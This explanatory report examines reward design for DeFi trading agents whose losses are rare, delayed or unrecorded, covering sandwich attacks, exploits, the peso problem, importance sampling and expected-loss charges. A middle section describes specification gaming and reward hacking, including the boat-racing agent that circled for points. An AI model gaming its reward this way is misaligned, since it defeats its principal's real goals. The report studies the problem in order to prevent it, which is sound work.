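# Reward design for trading agents whose losses are rare, delayed or unobservable

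## What does a trading agent do, and which of its costs can its reward miss?

A trading agent is a program that decides which assets to buy, sell or lend, and places the orders. It trades on behalf of a principal, who owns the money and rarely writes down what the agent should do in every state of the market. Instead, the principal or an engineer working for them chooses a number to serve as the agent's reward, usually some measure of profit, and a learning procedure searches for behaviour that makes it large. The principal's true return is the gain or loss after all costs, including those nobody saw. The reward and the true return differ when a cost is rare, arrives months after the decision that caused it, or goes unrecorded, so that the reward formula can't subtract it.

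All of this happens in decentralised finance (DeFi), where programs on a public blockchain carry out trades and loans without a bank or broker. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync. Software can use these programs at any hour, so they are well suited to automation. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, describes agents that move deposits towards the best yield, supply liquidity and trade on price gaps between markets, often using reinforcement learning.

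### How an agent learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning proceeds in steps. At each step the agent observes a state, which for a trader might hold prices, interest rates and its own balances. It takes an action, such as a swap or a deposit, and receives a reward. The rule that turns states into actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to more. They do not add up at face value, though. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as a sum in which later rewards count for less:

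G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and gives earlier rewards more weight, but it shrinks late losses as much as late gains.

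Because outcomes are uncertain, training aims to maximize expected return, which is the average return over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent does not know those probabilities and has to learn them from experience. Many learning methods need a large number of trials, and trials in a real market cost money, so designers use simulators or past records.

*SAiFE-gym* (2026), a simulator for agents that supply liquidity, uses a simple reward, the change in the value of the agent's position. That value is the agent's cash plus its holding of a risky asset at the market price, and the simulator subtracts network fees from the cash whenever the agent rearranges the position. The formula is sound, but a theft can lower a reward of this kind only if thefts occur in the simulated world.

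Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and next states that an earlier policy produced. *From Rules to Rewards* (2025) arranges lending-market data in this way for an agent that sets a pool's interest rates. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the new policy will consider actions the old one never took, and its estimates for those actions are pure extrapolation. An agent trained on a cautious trader's log, for example, would have very little data on reckless deposits.

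An agent built on a language model may not be trained on profit at all. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of 185 studies, distinguishes agents that adapt through examples in the prompt, agents that imitate demonstrations, and agents that learn from trading results by reinforcement learning. Only the last kind trains on profit. In ElizaOS, an open-source framework examined in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), one component writes wallet balances and prices into the prompt, the model picks an action such as a token swap, and another component updates a memory afterwards, all without changing the model itself.

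Profit matters again when people choose between agents. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compared 21 language models on live US stocks and prediction markets, and *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that an agent's framework affected its behaviour and outcomes more than its model did. A principal who deploys the winner of such a contest is selecting a combination of model, prompts and tools. The contest's scoring rule then acts as a reward, and any cost it omits has no effect on which agent is chosen.

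Yu, Zhao and Sui, two of whom work at the investment firm Pantera Capital, profiled ten DeFi investment projects as of November 2025 and found that three actively traded pooled funds. They picked the ten by hand, so the proportion can't be generalized to the whole market. Even when a wallet was public, they could not tell whether software or a person had triggered a given trade.

### Swapping, lending and supplying liquidity

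A swap exchanges one token for another, often with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of two assets and uses a formula to quote prices from the amount of each. The trader pays a trading fee to the pool. The trader also pays the network gas for processing the transaction, even if the transaction fails. Trades can also incur slippage, the gap between the price quoted before the trade and the average price the trade gets. Traders limit slippage by setting a tolerance, and the transaction is canceled if slippage exceeds it.

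An attacker can also see from the tolerance how much there is to take. *The Walls Have Ears* (2025) describes how a sandwich attack works. The attacker spots a large purchase among the pending transactions and pays a higher fee to buy the same token first, which raises the price. The victim's purchase then goes through at the worse price and raises it further. The attacker sells at once and keeps the difference. Suppose a trader expects 1,000 tokens, tolerates a shortfall of 1%, and receives 991. The trader's software counts the trade as successful because the shortfall is within the tolerance.

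In lending, depositors put tokens into a shared pool and earn interest from borrowers, who post collateral that is normally worth more than the loan. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) lists tasks an agent might do here: spreading deposits across lending platforms, managing collateral, and watching for liquidation, the forced sale of collateral whose value has fallen too close to the loan's. If collateral loses value faster than anyone liquidates it, some loans will exceed the collateral behind them, and the shortfall is bad debt. Depositors' balances may look unchanged for a long time, even though they add up to more than the pool's assets are worth.

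A liquidity supplier places tokens in an automated market maker's reserves in return for a share of the trading fees. When the relative price of the two tokens moves, the supplier ends up holding more of the one that fell and less of the one that rose, and would have done better keeping both. Traders call the difference impermanent loss. *Concentrated Liquidity Provision* (2026) trains an agent to supply liquidity, using a reward that combines fees, impermanent loss and the cost of rearranging the position.

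Depositors and liquidity suppliers also risk losing all their money to an exploit, an attack that uses a flaw in the program holding it. Someone who only swaps is exposed to that program during a single transaction.

### How often, how late, and on what record

These costs differ in how often they occur, how long after the decision they appear, and whether any record shows them as costs. These three properties are largely unrelated, so sorting the costs into visible and hidden ones would conflate them.

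| Cost | How often | When it appears | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading fee | Every swap | At once | The exact amount |
| Gas | Every transaction | At once | The exact amount |
| Slippage | Most swaps | At once | Visible if the agent kept the quoted price |
| Sandwich attack | Common on some blockchains, almost absent on others | At once | The trades are public, but no entry marks the attack or gives the price without it |
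| Bad debt | Uncommon | Often weeks or months later | The pool's accounts, well before the depositor's balance |
| Exploit | Rare | At any time while the money is in the pool | Unmistakable |

Gas fees are frequent, prompt and visible, but a reward can still omit them. Xia and colleagues singled out 80 studies because they tested agents' actual trading decisions, and 47 of these reported explicit transaction costs. Only one of the 19 studies from the earlier search did so, compared with 46 of the 61 from the later search. This increase does not necessarily mean that practice improved, because the searches differed and the reviewers coded the two groups in different depth.

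Sandwich attacks can be very frequent without appearing in a trading agent's accounts, and an agent's exposure to them depends heavily on where it trades. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched three years of trading on six blockchains, up to June 2026, for attacks on trades that were supposed to have some protection against them. They found 28 million on Solana, or roughly 25,600 a day, which earned the attackers $345 million after fees, about $12 per attack. They found none on Arbitrum and Monad. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) likewise found no sustained attacks on rollups, networks that process transactions on Ethereum's behalf, where pending trades stay private.

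All 28 million of those attacks are on a public ledger, but Heimbach and colleagues still had to infer them. They looked for an address that bought and then resold nearly the same amount in the same pool, with somebody else's purchase in between. To avoid counting ordinary fast trading, they kept only bots with at least 100 such patterns, most of them profitable. In 36% of the Solana cases, more than one trade lay between the attacker's two, and the researchers could not tell which had been the target. An agent's own transaction log will not always show who the victim was either.

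Each victim's loss can be large enough to matter. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) counted 3,126 privately submitted Ethereum trades that attackers sandwiched in November and December 2024. The victims lost about $409,000, an average of $131 a trade.

Whether the reward reflects such a loss depends on how the designer computes profit. For the trader who received 991 tokens instead of 1,000, a reward based on the wallet's real balance would fall by the value of nine tokens but would not show why. A reward based on quoted prices would not fall. A reward from a simulator that replays old market data would not fall either, because the traders in that data cannot react to the agent's trade.

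By contrast, an exploit that empties a pool is obvious without a detection rule, but an agent may trade for years without encountering one. A longer history helps with rare losses only if they were recorded, and with bad debt only if the history extends until the shortfall appears.

### Two lending pools

Suppose a principal has $100 to lend for a year and an agent chooses between two pools. Pool A is safe and pays 5%. Pool B pays 12%, but there is a 10% chance that an exploit during the year takes both the deposit and the interest. This chance is the event probability, p.

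Pool A turns $100 into $105. Pool B turns it into $112 with 90% probability and loses all of it otherwise, so its expected value is 0.9 × $112 = $100.80, a return of 0.8%. A reward that counts only interest puts B ahead by 7 percentage points, but A's true expected return is 4.2 points higher. Which pool has the higher expected return depends on p, the probability that B loses everything. The pools break even when (1 − p) × 1.12 = 1.05, which gives p = 6.25%. Below that, B is the better choice for a principal who cares only about the average return.

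The example is simpler than real cases because it assumes that everyone knows p, that an exploit takes everything, and that Pool A cannot fail. Even so, a principal who checks on the agent after one year has a 90% chance of finding that Pool B did better.

### A wrong reward and a badly learned one

An agent that puts everything into Pool B because its reward counts only interest is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Many researchers call this reward hacking. An agent can do this without intending any trick or knowing that exploits exist.

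In the best-known case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent played a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race and repeatedly caught fire, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the idea. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in strictly opposite order. Interest alone and expected true return form such a pair, because interest alone ranks "deposit in B" above "deposit in A" and expected true return ranks it below.

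Leaving out a cost does not always reverse the order of two choices. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. If the reward covers only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If it covers the attic and the bedroom, no reversal occurs. Roughly, an omission is harmless when everything left out matters less in total than any single thing included. A reward for the two pools could leave out 50 cents of gas per deposit without changing the order of A and B, but leaving out an expected loss of $11.20 would change it.

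Skalse and colleagues prove a less comforting general result. If an agent can mix its actions in any proportions, a simplified reward is always hackable with respect to the true one, unless it ranks all policies the same way the true reward does or is constant and so useless for training. They acknowledge that this standard is strict. A reward counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two possible policies in opposite order, whether or not training would lead an agent to those policies.

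An agent can also learn to choose Pool B when its reward is correct. Even if the reward subtracts the whole deposit when an exploit occurs, training never includes that penalty if the agent's simulator produces no exploits or its past records contain none. Murphy notes that a correct reward can still be hard to optimise, particularly when informative feedback is rare. Picking a language-model agent by its trading results over three quiet months has the same weakness, however carefully the scoring rule counts losses.

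The two faults look the same from outside, but a designer can tell them apart by running a made-up exploit through the reward formula. If the reward does not fall, the formula omits the cost and needs rewriting. If the reward falls by the full deposit, the formula counts that cost correctly, and the problem is in what the agent has experienced or how it learned from it.

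## Why does an agent's own experience underprice a rare loss?

An agent may choose Pool B even when its reward subtracts the whole deposit after an exploit, because most records of B contain no exploit. At p = 10%, 90% of one-year histories and 59% of five-year histories (0.9 to the fifth power) contain no exploit. In these records, B pays 12% every year and A pays 5%.

In the other histories, B's average return is too low. A single exploit in five years brings it down to −10.4%, far below the true 0.8%. Averaged over all possible five-year histories, the two errors cancel, so the average past return is an unbiased estimate. But an agent has only one history, and more often than not the average from that history overstates B's true return.

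### What a clean record can rule out

A clean record is still evidence about p, and a longer one is stronger evidence. The table's unit is the pool-year, which is one pool watched for one year.

| Clean pool-years | Chance of such a record if p = 10% | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 9.5% |
| 47 | 0.7% | 6.2% |

The upper bound on p is 9.5% because, if p were any higher, thirty clean pool-years would happen less than 5% of the time. The two pools break even at p = 6.25%, so thirty clean pool-years are too few to show which is better. It takes 47 to bring the bound below 6.25%. Watching thirty pools for one year counts as thirty pool-years only if their exploits are independent. Thirty copies of one program may share a flaw, in which case a clean record is much weaker evidence.

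The rarer an event is, the longer the record needed to estimate its probability. Lam and Meesena (2026) point out in *Safe Start* that counting how often a very rare event occurs will usually give an estimate of zero. They measure the difficulty by the estimate's standard deviation relative to the event's probability, p. For a single observation this ratio is √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 at p = 10% and about 10 at p = 1%. The number of observations needed grows with the square of the ratio, so a pool with p = 1% takes 11 times as many years to measure with the same relative accuracy as a pool with p = 10%.

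Replaying a log of five clean years a million times gives an agent no new evidence about rare losses. The extra passes bring its estimate closer to the log's average of 12%, but that average is wrong. A simulator that takes its exploit rate from the same log will also produce no exploits, however many years it simulates.

Even an exploit that does appear in the record may not leave a lasting impression. Many learning methods move an estimate part of the way towards each new reward:

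new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate. This is the simplest case of temporal-difference (TD) learning, which generally also counts the estimated value of later rewards. With α at 0.1, an exploit cuts the estimate for Pool B from 12 to 0.8. Each clean year then closes a tenth of the gap to 12. After five, the estimate is 5.4, which is above Pool A's 5, so the agent goes back to B. It can keep watching B while its money is in A because the ledger is public. A smaller α makes the estimate steadier but slower to learn. If α shrinks over time in the right way, the estimate settles on the true average, but only after enough exploits have happened to show how frequent they are.

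### Picking the best of many policies

Designers usually compare many policies before deploying one, which makes a missing loss more harmful. Suppose eleven policies put 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the money in Pool B, and the rest in Pool A. In a year without the loss, the all-B policy ranks first with a 12% return and the all-A policy ranks last with 5%. Their true expected returns are in the reverse order, from 0.8% for all-B to 5% for all-A. A designer who picks the policy with the highest return that year therefore picks the one most exposed to the loss.

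Underpricing a rare loss differs from the better-known problem of picking a lucky winner. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) simulated a researcher who tests many independent strategies on pure noise and keeps the best. The winner's score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of strategies tried. With 1,000 strategies, the winner typically scored about five times as high in the selection period as it did on later data. Testing on a second period exposes a lucky winner because its luck doesn't carry over.

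The all-B policy would probably pass the same test. There is an 81% chance that the selection year and the test year are both clean, in which case B earns 12% in each and the principal becomes more confident in the wrong policy.

Corrections for the number of strategies tried have the same limit. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of performance, is the average return above a safe rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes Bailey and López de Prado's "deflated" version, which allows for how many variants a researcher tested and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. *Is it a great Autonomous FX Trading Strategy* (2021) restates another result by Bailey and colleagues, which gives a minimum length for the test history. A researcher needs at most 2 × ln N years of data to keep the best of N worthless strategies from showing an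 expected Sharpe ratio of 1, which is 4.6 years for ten strategies and 13.8 for a thousand. Both corrections use the returns on record, and Pool B's clean record shows 12% every year, so its standard deviation is zero and its Sharpe ratio is infinite.

Evidence from real strategies is weaker than the arithmetic might suggest. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compared each strategy's risk in the 12 months before and after launch. Between 49% and 59% of strategies looked riskier after launch, depending on which of five measures was used, and the measures of large losses worsened most. Chance would give about 50%, so the effect is modest. But 12 months is too short to include most rare losses, and if neither year contains one, the comparison would miss that risk.

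Choosing pools by their past returns favours those exposed to a rare loss only when they pay more. If Pool B paid 4%, it would rank last even with no exploit in its history, so the missing exploit would do no harm. Risky pools often pay more, though, because depositors who suspect a danger want to be compensated for it.

### The peso problem

Economists encountered the same problem in currency markets. By the early 1970s, the Mexican peso had been fixed to the dollar for about two decades, yet Mexican bank deposits paid noticeably more interest than American ones. The data up to then showed the extra interest but no devaluation. In 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it fell by 46%. The higher interest had compensated depositors for a risk that had not yet appeared in the data, and economists call this a peso problem.

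Lewis (1991) formalizes this in *Was there a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*. Suppose investors think interest rates will follow a new pattern with probability π and the current pattern otherwise. Their forecast is a weighted average of the two. If the change doesn't come during the period under study, their forecasts will repeatedly look wrong in the same direction, by π times the difference between the patterns. Lewis applied this to the years from 1979 to 1982, when the US Federal Reserve let interest rates swing widely and many investors expected it to give up the policy, as it did in late 1982. Lewis notes that the bias disappears in a large enough sample that includes the other pattern.

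The formula also applies to Pool B. A clean year returns 112 percentage points more than a year with an exploit, so the clean record overstates B's expected return by a tenth of that, or 11.2 points.

An economist who studies a record in which the rare loss never occurred may wrongly conclude that investors were irrational. Krasker (1980) argued in *The 'peso problem' in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets* that standard tests of whether a currency market is efficient can fail when a large jump is possible but unlikely. A trading agent that learns from the same record makes a costlier mistake, because it acts on its conclusion by moving the money into B.

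The agent might therefore learn something from Pool B's higher interest that it can't learn from the pool's history. If depositors judged the risk correctly and cared only about average returns, a yield of 12% would imply that p is 6.25%. But a yield reflects both the chance of a loss and how much people dread it. In *Do peso problems explain the returns to the carry trade?*, Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2011) studied a strategy of borrowing in low-interest currencies and lending in high-interest ones. They attribute its large average profits to a peso problem. The missing event in their account is a loss at a time when investors value money unusually highly, rather than mainly a huge loss. An agent that read the extra yield as probability times loss would get p wrong in such a market. In the two-pool example, depositors have simply misjudged the risk, since p is 10%, not 6.25%.

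This explanation can also be overused, because anyone can attribute a puzzling profit to the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) criticizes many researchers for mentioning the peso problem and then leaving extreme events out of their analysis. It adds that the usual models of sudden jumps can be calibrated only after the jump.

### Making the rare event common in a simulator

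If the agent sees too few exploits, a designer can simulate more, but this could teach the agent that exploits are common. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) solves this problem with importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often than they occur and then gives each a smaller weight.

They begin by splitting the environment in two. From state s, with a small probability ε that may differ from state to state, a rare event decides what happens next. Otherwise the next state depends on the agent's action a in the normal way:

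chance that s′ comes next = ε × g + (1 − ε) × f

Here s′ is a possible next state, g is its probability if a rare event occurs, and f is its probability in normal operation. The agent's action affects f but not g. Frank and colleagues also require the event to have a large effect on the agent's expected return, so a harmless event doesn't count, however rare it is.

The simulator then replaces ε with a higher rate, ε̂, and leaves f and g alone. To correct for the change, the algorithm multiplies what it learns from each rare event by ε/ε̂ and what it learns from each normal step by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). Suppose exploits strike Pool B in half of all simulated years instead of a tenth. Each exploit gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each clean year gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The average return is

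0.5 × 0.2 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1.8 × 12 = 0.8

which is the correct value. The chance that thirty simulated years contain no exploit drops from 4% to about one in a billion, and the agent needs roughly 2.6 times fewer simulated years for the same precision.

How far to raise the rate depends on how much the event matters, which the agent doesn't know at the start. Frank and colleagues' algorithm, REASA (rare-event adaptive stochastic approximation), adjusts the rate, ε̂, as it learns. It starts with ε̂ at one half. At every step it draws either a rare event or a normal transition, applies the weight and updates its estimate of the state's value. It also keeps running totals of how much rare events and normal steps each contribute to that value. It then sets ε̂ to the rare events' share of the combined total, ignoring signs, and keeps it away from 0 and 1 so that both kinds of step continue to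 appear. For Pool B over a single year, exploits contribute 0.1 × 100 = 10 and clean years 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the rate would settle at about 48%.

Frank and colleagues first tested REASA on small random environments in which the rare event had a probability of 0.001 per step. For every step REASA took, they gave ordinary TD learning 2,300, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event. REASA still produced better estimates. REASA, which needs only the rate of the rare event, did nearly as well as an older method that has to know and control every transition probability in the simulator.

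Frank and colleagues' larger test was a telecommunications network that joined ten cities by nine links, with no spare routes. Each link failed about once in four years and cut off traffic, at great cost. They put the daily chance of a failure somewhere in the network at 0.00896. REASA raised it to 0.155, so that each link failed about every 54 days, and quickly settled on a value for the network. Ordinary TD learning fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value. The difference matters when each simulated decade takes a lot of computation.

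### When p is uncertain and the agent picks its exposure

REASA requires that the designer know the true probability of the event and that the event not depend on the agent's current action. Link failures nearly meet both conditions, since an engineer can look up how often cables break, but the conditions are harder to meet for exploits.

The correction weights depend on the true p, so an error in the designer's estimate of p biases the result. If the designer believes that p is 3% when it is really 10%, the weighted average for Pool B converges to 8.64%, and the agent prefers B to A. More simulation only brings the average closer to that wrong value. If the designer estimates p from a record with no exploits, the estimate is zero, so simulated exploits get no weight and the agent values Pool B at 12% however many collapses it simulates. Frank and colleagues mention that an algorithm could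 learn the true probability from data, but they expect this to be difficult in practice.

The condition about actions is less restrictive than it sounds, at least for a small depositor. An exploit of Pool B happens whether or not the agent has money there, so the agent controls only whether it loses anything. A designer can include the location of the deposit in the state, so that the chance of a loss is 10% in the state "money in B" and zero in "money in A". The basic version of REASA allows this because ε can differ between states, but the version for large problems uses a single rate for all states. Neither version covers an agent whose deposit is big enough to make the pool a more attractive target, because the agent's action then changes p.

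A different difficulty appears when the agent is improving its policy and not just evaluating a fixed one. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, a master's thesis that shares the earlier paper's title, Frank (2009) let the agent design the ten-city network itself. REASA and a standard learning method performed almost identically. The agent began by building far too many links and then pruned them. With so many spare routes, a broken link did no harm, so oversampling failures taught the agent little. Frank thought the result was particular to this task. A lending agent that starts with its money in Pool B and never sees an exploit has no such protection.

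*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) deals with changing policies by alternating between improving the policy and adjusting the simulator's settings to make the policy's learning signal less noisy. The algorithm doesn't have to be told which events matter. In one test, a car had to climb out of a valley, and in 1% of episodes the landscape shifted and all penalties were a thousand times larger. OFFER came to simulate the shifted landscape about 80% of the time, or 90% when the agent couldn't tell which landscape it was in, and it learned to cope with both landscapes. A standard method improved in ordinary episodes but made almost no progress overall, because the rare ones accounted for nearly all of the penalty. But OFFER can find a dangerous setting only if the simulator has one, and its weights still use the true probabilities.

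### Newer methods

Research from 2025 and 2026 has made more progress on events that depend on the agent's choices than on unknown probabilities. Lam and Meesena describe a "curse of circularity" in problems where decisions change the chance of a disaster, because a good way to sample disasters depends on the final decision, which the algorithm hasn't found yet. Updating the sampling method as the algorithm runs helps, but they prove that it isn't always enough. From a risky starting point, the penalty for disaster can change so steeply that a large adjustment badly overshoots and small ones take far too long.

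Lam and Meesena's remedy is to start from a decision that is at least about as safe as the best one. They tested this on a portfolio of ten assets, trying to minimize the average loss in the worst 1 in 100,000 outcomes. With both a safe start and importance sampling, 98% to 100% of runs succeeded at two of the six step sizes they tried. Without either one, no run succeeded at any step size. For a lending agent, a safe start would presumably mean beginning with everything in Pool A. But they assume that risk varies smoothly with the decision and that the designer can simulate the randomness correctly. In the portfolio test, they knew the distribution of returns exactly.

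In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study rare events that the agent itself causes. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a trading agent built on one might, very rarely, send an irreversible payment that nobody wanted. Yang and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it produces the rare output more often, then weight each result by how likely the original model was to produce it. For one class of events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling. Even so, on the smaller of the two models tested, estimates for events rarer than one in ten million could be off by a factor of about 16.

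This works because anyone who can run the original model can get its probabilities, but no one can look up the chance of a flaw in a lending pool. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025), which uses importance sampling to move policies from simulators to the real world, acknowledges that in practice no one explicitly knows the real-world distribution.

A designer who doesn't know p can still run the simulator at several values and find where the preferred policy changes. For the two pools, it changes at p = 6.25%, so a rough estimate is enough if it is clearly above or below that value. Thirty pool-years without a loss are consistent with any p from 0 to 9.5%, so the designer needs evidence from outside the pool's own record to narrow the range.

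## How can the reward charge for an exploit before it happens?

A designer who knows p doesn't have to wait for an exploit, or even simulate one. The reward can subtract its average cost every year:

expected-loss charge = p × loss if the exploit happens

An exploit of Pool B takes the $100 deposit and $12 of interest, so the charge is 0.10 × $112 = $11.20. The reward for a year in B is then $0.80 whether or not an exploit happens that year, so Pool A's $5 is the higher reward from the start of training. The charge also corrects old records, because each year without an exploit in B's log then counts as a 0.8% return instead of 12%.

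If an agent can move its money at any time, the designer has to deduct the charge daily. If the designer deducted it once a year, the agent could learn to withdraw the day before. A yearly p of 10% is a daily chance of about 0.029%, which makes the charge roughly 3 cents a day on $100.

### Why the average return does not change

An agent that maximizes expected return compares actions by their value, Q. This is the average total of discounted rewards that follows from taking action a in state s:

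Q(s, a) = E[r | s, a] + γ × E[V(s′) | s, a]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the expected total reward from s′ onward, and E[… | s, a] is the average given state s and action a. The random reward r affects Q only through its average, so replacing r with that average leaves the value of every action unchanged, as long as the next states stay the same.

The charge does reduce the noise. With random exploits, B's yearly return has a standard deviation of $33.60, while A's true lead over B is only $4.20. An agent would need about 256 simulated years to bring the standard error of B's average down to half of that lead, but with the charge, one year is enough.

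The charge has to be right on average for each action the agent can take. Suppose one pool has a p of 2% and another 18%, and the designer charges both at 10%. The charges are correct on average across the two pools, but the agent can choose how to split its money between them. If the dangerous pool pays slightly more, the agent will put all its money there.

### The income lost in later years

An exploit also leaves the agent with less to invest afterwards. Suppose the agent puts $100 in Pool B for one year, then moves whatever is left to Pool A for another. The expected balance is $100.80 after the first year and $105.84 after the second, a gain of $5.84. If a simulator subtracts the $11.20 charge from the reward but never removes money from the account, it credits $0.80 for the first year and 5% of $112, or $5.60, for the second. The total of $6.40 is 56 cents too high because it leaves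 out the 10% chance of losing the $5.60 of second-year interest.

One remedy is to let exploits go on emptying the simulated account at random. The reward includes the charge every year and leaves out the actual loss, which would otherwise count twice, but an agent that has lost its money earns nothing from then on. The other remedy is to leave the account alone and add the lost future income to the charge:

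charge = p × [loss now + γ × (V after a clean year − V after an exploit)]

With no discounting, this gives 0.10 × ($112 + $5.60) = $11.76 for the two-year plan, which corrects the total to $5.84. The adjustment grows with the horizon. If the money would have stayed in Pool A for nine more years, the charge rises to $17.37. The first remedy leaves some noise in later rewards, while the second depends on V, which the agent is still learning.

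A simpler method is to deduct the charge from the simulated balance, so that $100 in B becomes $100.80. This gives the correct expected total here because all returns are proportional to the balance. It would fail for a principal who has to close the fund after a total loss, because gradual deductions never trigger the closure.

When an exploit happens in live trading, the reward should not subtract the lost deposit a second time, but the loss still belongs in the principal's accounts and in the next estimate of p.

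### How many exploits, and how large

Pool B's p is an assumption, but for a real pool the designer has to estimate it. The most complete recent count of such losses is in Bundi's *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (2026). Bundi merged seven public lists and found 1,075 events between February 2020 and May 2026 that cost DeFi users $9.45 billion. The count includes insider theft and configuration mistakes as well as exploits in the strict sense. Lending accounted for 207 of the events, or about 33 a year, and $2.2 billion of the losses.

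A few events dominate the total. The average loss was $8.79 million, while the median was $0.5 million. Bridges, which move tokens between blockchains, accounted for 6% of the events and 34% of the money. DefiLlama (2026), whose data several of these studies use, counted 99 hacks in the second quarter of 2026, more than in any earlier quarter. Two of them accounted for over 80% of the value stolen. In Immunefi's *What an Onchain Hack Actually Costs*, the five largest of 191 hacks in 2024 and 2025 accounted for 62% of the money stolen, though that total includes centralized exchanges, which lost more than all other victims combined.

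Such concentration makes averages unstable. Bundi estimates an index of how slowly the chance of a larger loss falls as the loss grows. A value of 1 or more means that the average loss is infinite. The estimate is 1.87 for bridges and 0.75 for lending, but the lending estimate drops to 0.35 without the single largest event. A depositor's expected loss is finite because nobody can lose more than the deposit and its interest. Bundi similarly caps each simulated loss at the size of the largest pool in its sector.

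None of these counts gives p directly, because a yearly rate per protocol also requires the number of protocols that had no exploit, which incident lists leave out. Thirty-three lending events a year would be a rate of 11% among 300 lending protocols, which is above the 6.25% at which Pools A and B break even, but only 3.3% among 1,000, which is below it. Many events also take only part of a pool.

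The share of all deposits lost in a year is easier to calculate and already combines the probability of a loss with its size. If an agent spreads its money across pools in proportion to their deposits, this share is the expected-loss charge. Bundi fitted one distribution to the number of events and another to their size, then simulated 200,000 years for each sector. The expected yearly loss for the ten largest lending platforms was between 0.47% and 0.64% of deposits.

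Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* divides losses, excluding fraud, by deposits for whole blockchains. Two further estimates come from press reports. BeInCrypto's *DeFi Lending Hacks Now Cost Users Just $3 for Every $10,000 Locked* describes a calculation by Alex McFarlane, founder of Keyring Network, and Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) cites one by Pigi Finance.

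| Estimate | What it covers | Share of deposits lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| McFarlane, in BeInCrypto | Lending without bridge attacks, 12 months to May 2026 | 0.031% |
| Immunefi | DeFi on Ethereum, Solana and BNB Chain, 2025 | 0.33–0.42% |
| Bundi | Ten largest lending platforms, modelled on 2020–2026 | 0.47–0.64% |
| Pigi Finance, in Protos | Attacks on DeFi protocols without bridges, five years | 3.37% |

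The highest figure is about a hundred times the lowest. McFarlane's is too low for most lenders, because an attack on a bridge can leave a lending pool holding worthless collateral. In April 2026 attackers took $292 million through a bridge used by KelpDAO, and Immunefi reports that this caused up to $230 million in bad debt on Aave, a large lending platform. Adding that debt would raise McFarlane's rate to as much as 0.26%. Pigi Finance's figure is probably too high now, because it averages over earlier, more dangerous years. An article carried by cryptonewz (2025) put annualized losses at 30.07% in 2020 and 0.47% in 2024.

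Even at 3.37%, Pool B would be a much better choice than Pool A. The case against B depends on B being far more dangerous than the average pool, which we can't determine from averages.

### How much comes back

The charge should cover only what depositors lose after any recovery. If they recovered 37.5% of their money after an exploit, B's charge would fall from $11.20 to $7 and the two pools would tie.

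Recovery rates vary even more than loss rates. DefiLlama calls recoveries "extremely rare", and CryptoRank's *DeFi Hacks Top $137M in Early 2026 as Security Failures Mount* (2026) reports that $9 million of $137 million was recovered, or about 7%. Helius' *Solana Hacks, Bugs, and Security Exploits* reports that about $469 million of the $600 million lost on Solana up to early 2025, or 78%, was covered by recovered funds, reimbursements and intervention by the protocols. Depositors usually have no right to reimbursement, so for a new pool it is safer to assume that they will get little back.

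Bundi found that four of the ten largest lending platforms keep a reserve against losses. Each reserve was larger than its platform's expected yearly loss, but on average the reserves covered only about 5% of the loss that the model predicts will occur once in a thousand years. The reserves are also held in the same system of programs that they insure, so one flaw could affect both the reserves and the programs.

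### Cover prices as estimates of p

Sellers of protection against exploits have a financial reason to estimate p well. Nexus Mutual, the longest-running seller, is a pool of capital whose members cover each other's losses. In *Lower Price, Same Industry Leading Cover*, it offered a year's cover on 11 established protocols for less than 1% of the amount covered. That price is compatible with Bundi's expected losses of about half a percent.

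The price includes more than the expected loss. Nexus Mutual explains that underwriters commit the mutual's own tokens to the protocols they back, and that the mutual destroys some of those tokens when it pays a claim. Underwriters want a return for taking that risk. The price also depends on supply and demand. Nexus Mutual's *Pricing* describes how an advisory board sets the starting price of cover, which then falls towards a target set by the managers of the underwriting pools. Purchases push the price back up, and Nexus Mutual adds a surcharge once buyers have taken more than 90% of the capacity. A rise in price may therefore mean that p has risen or that capital has run short.

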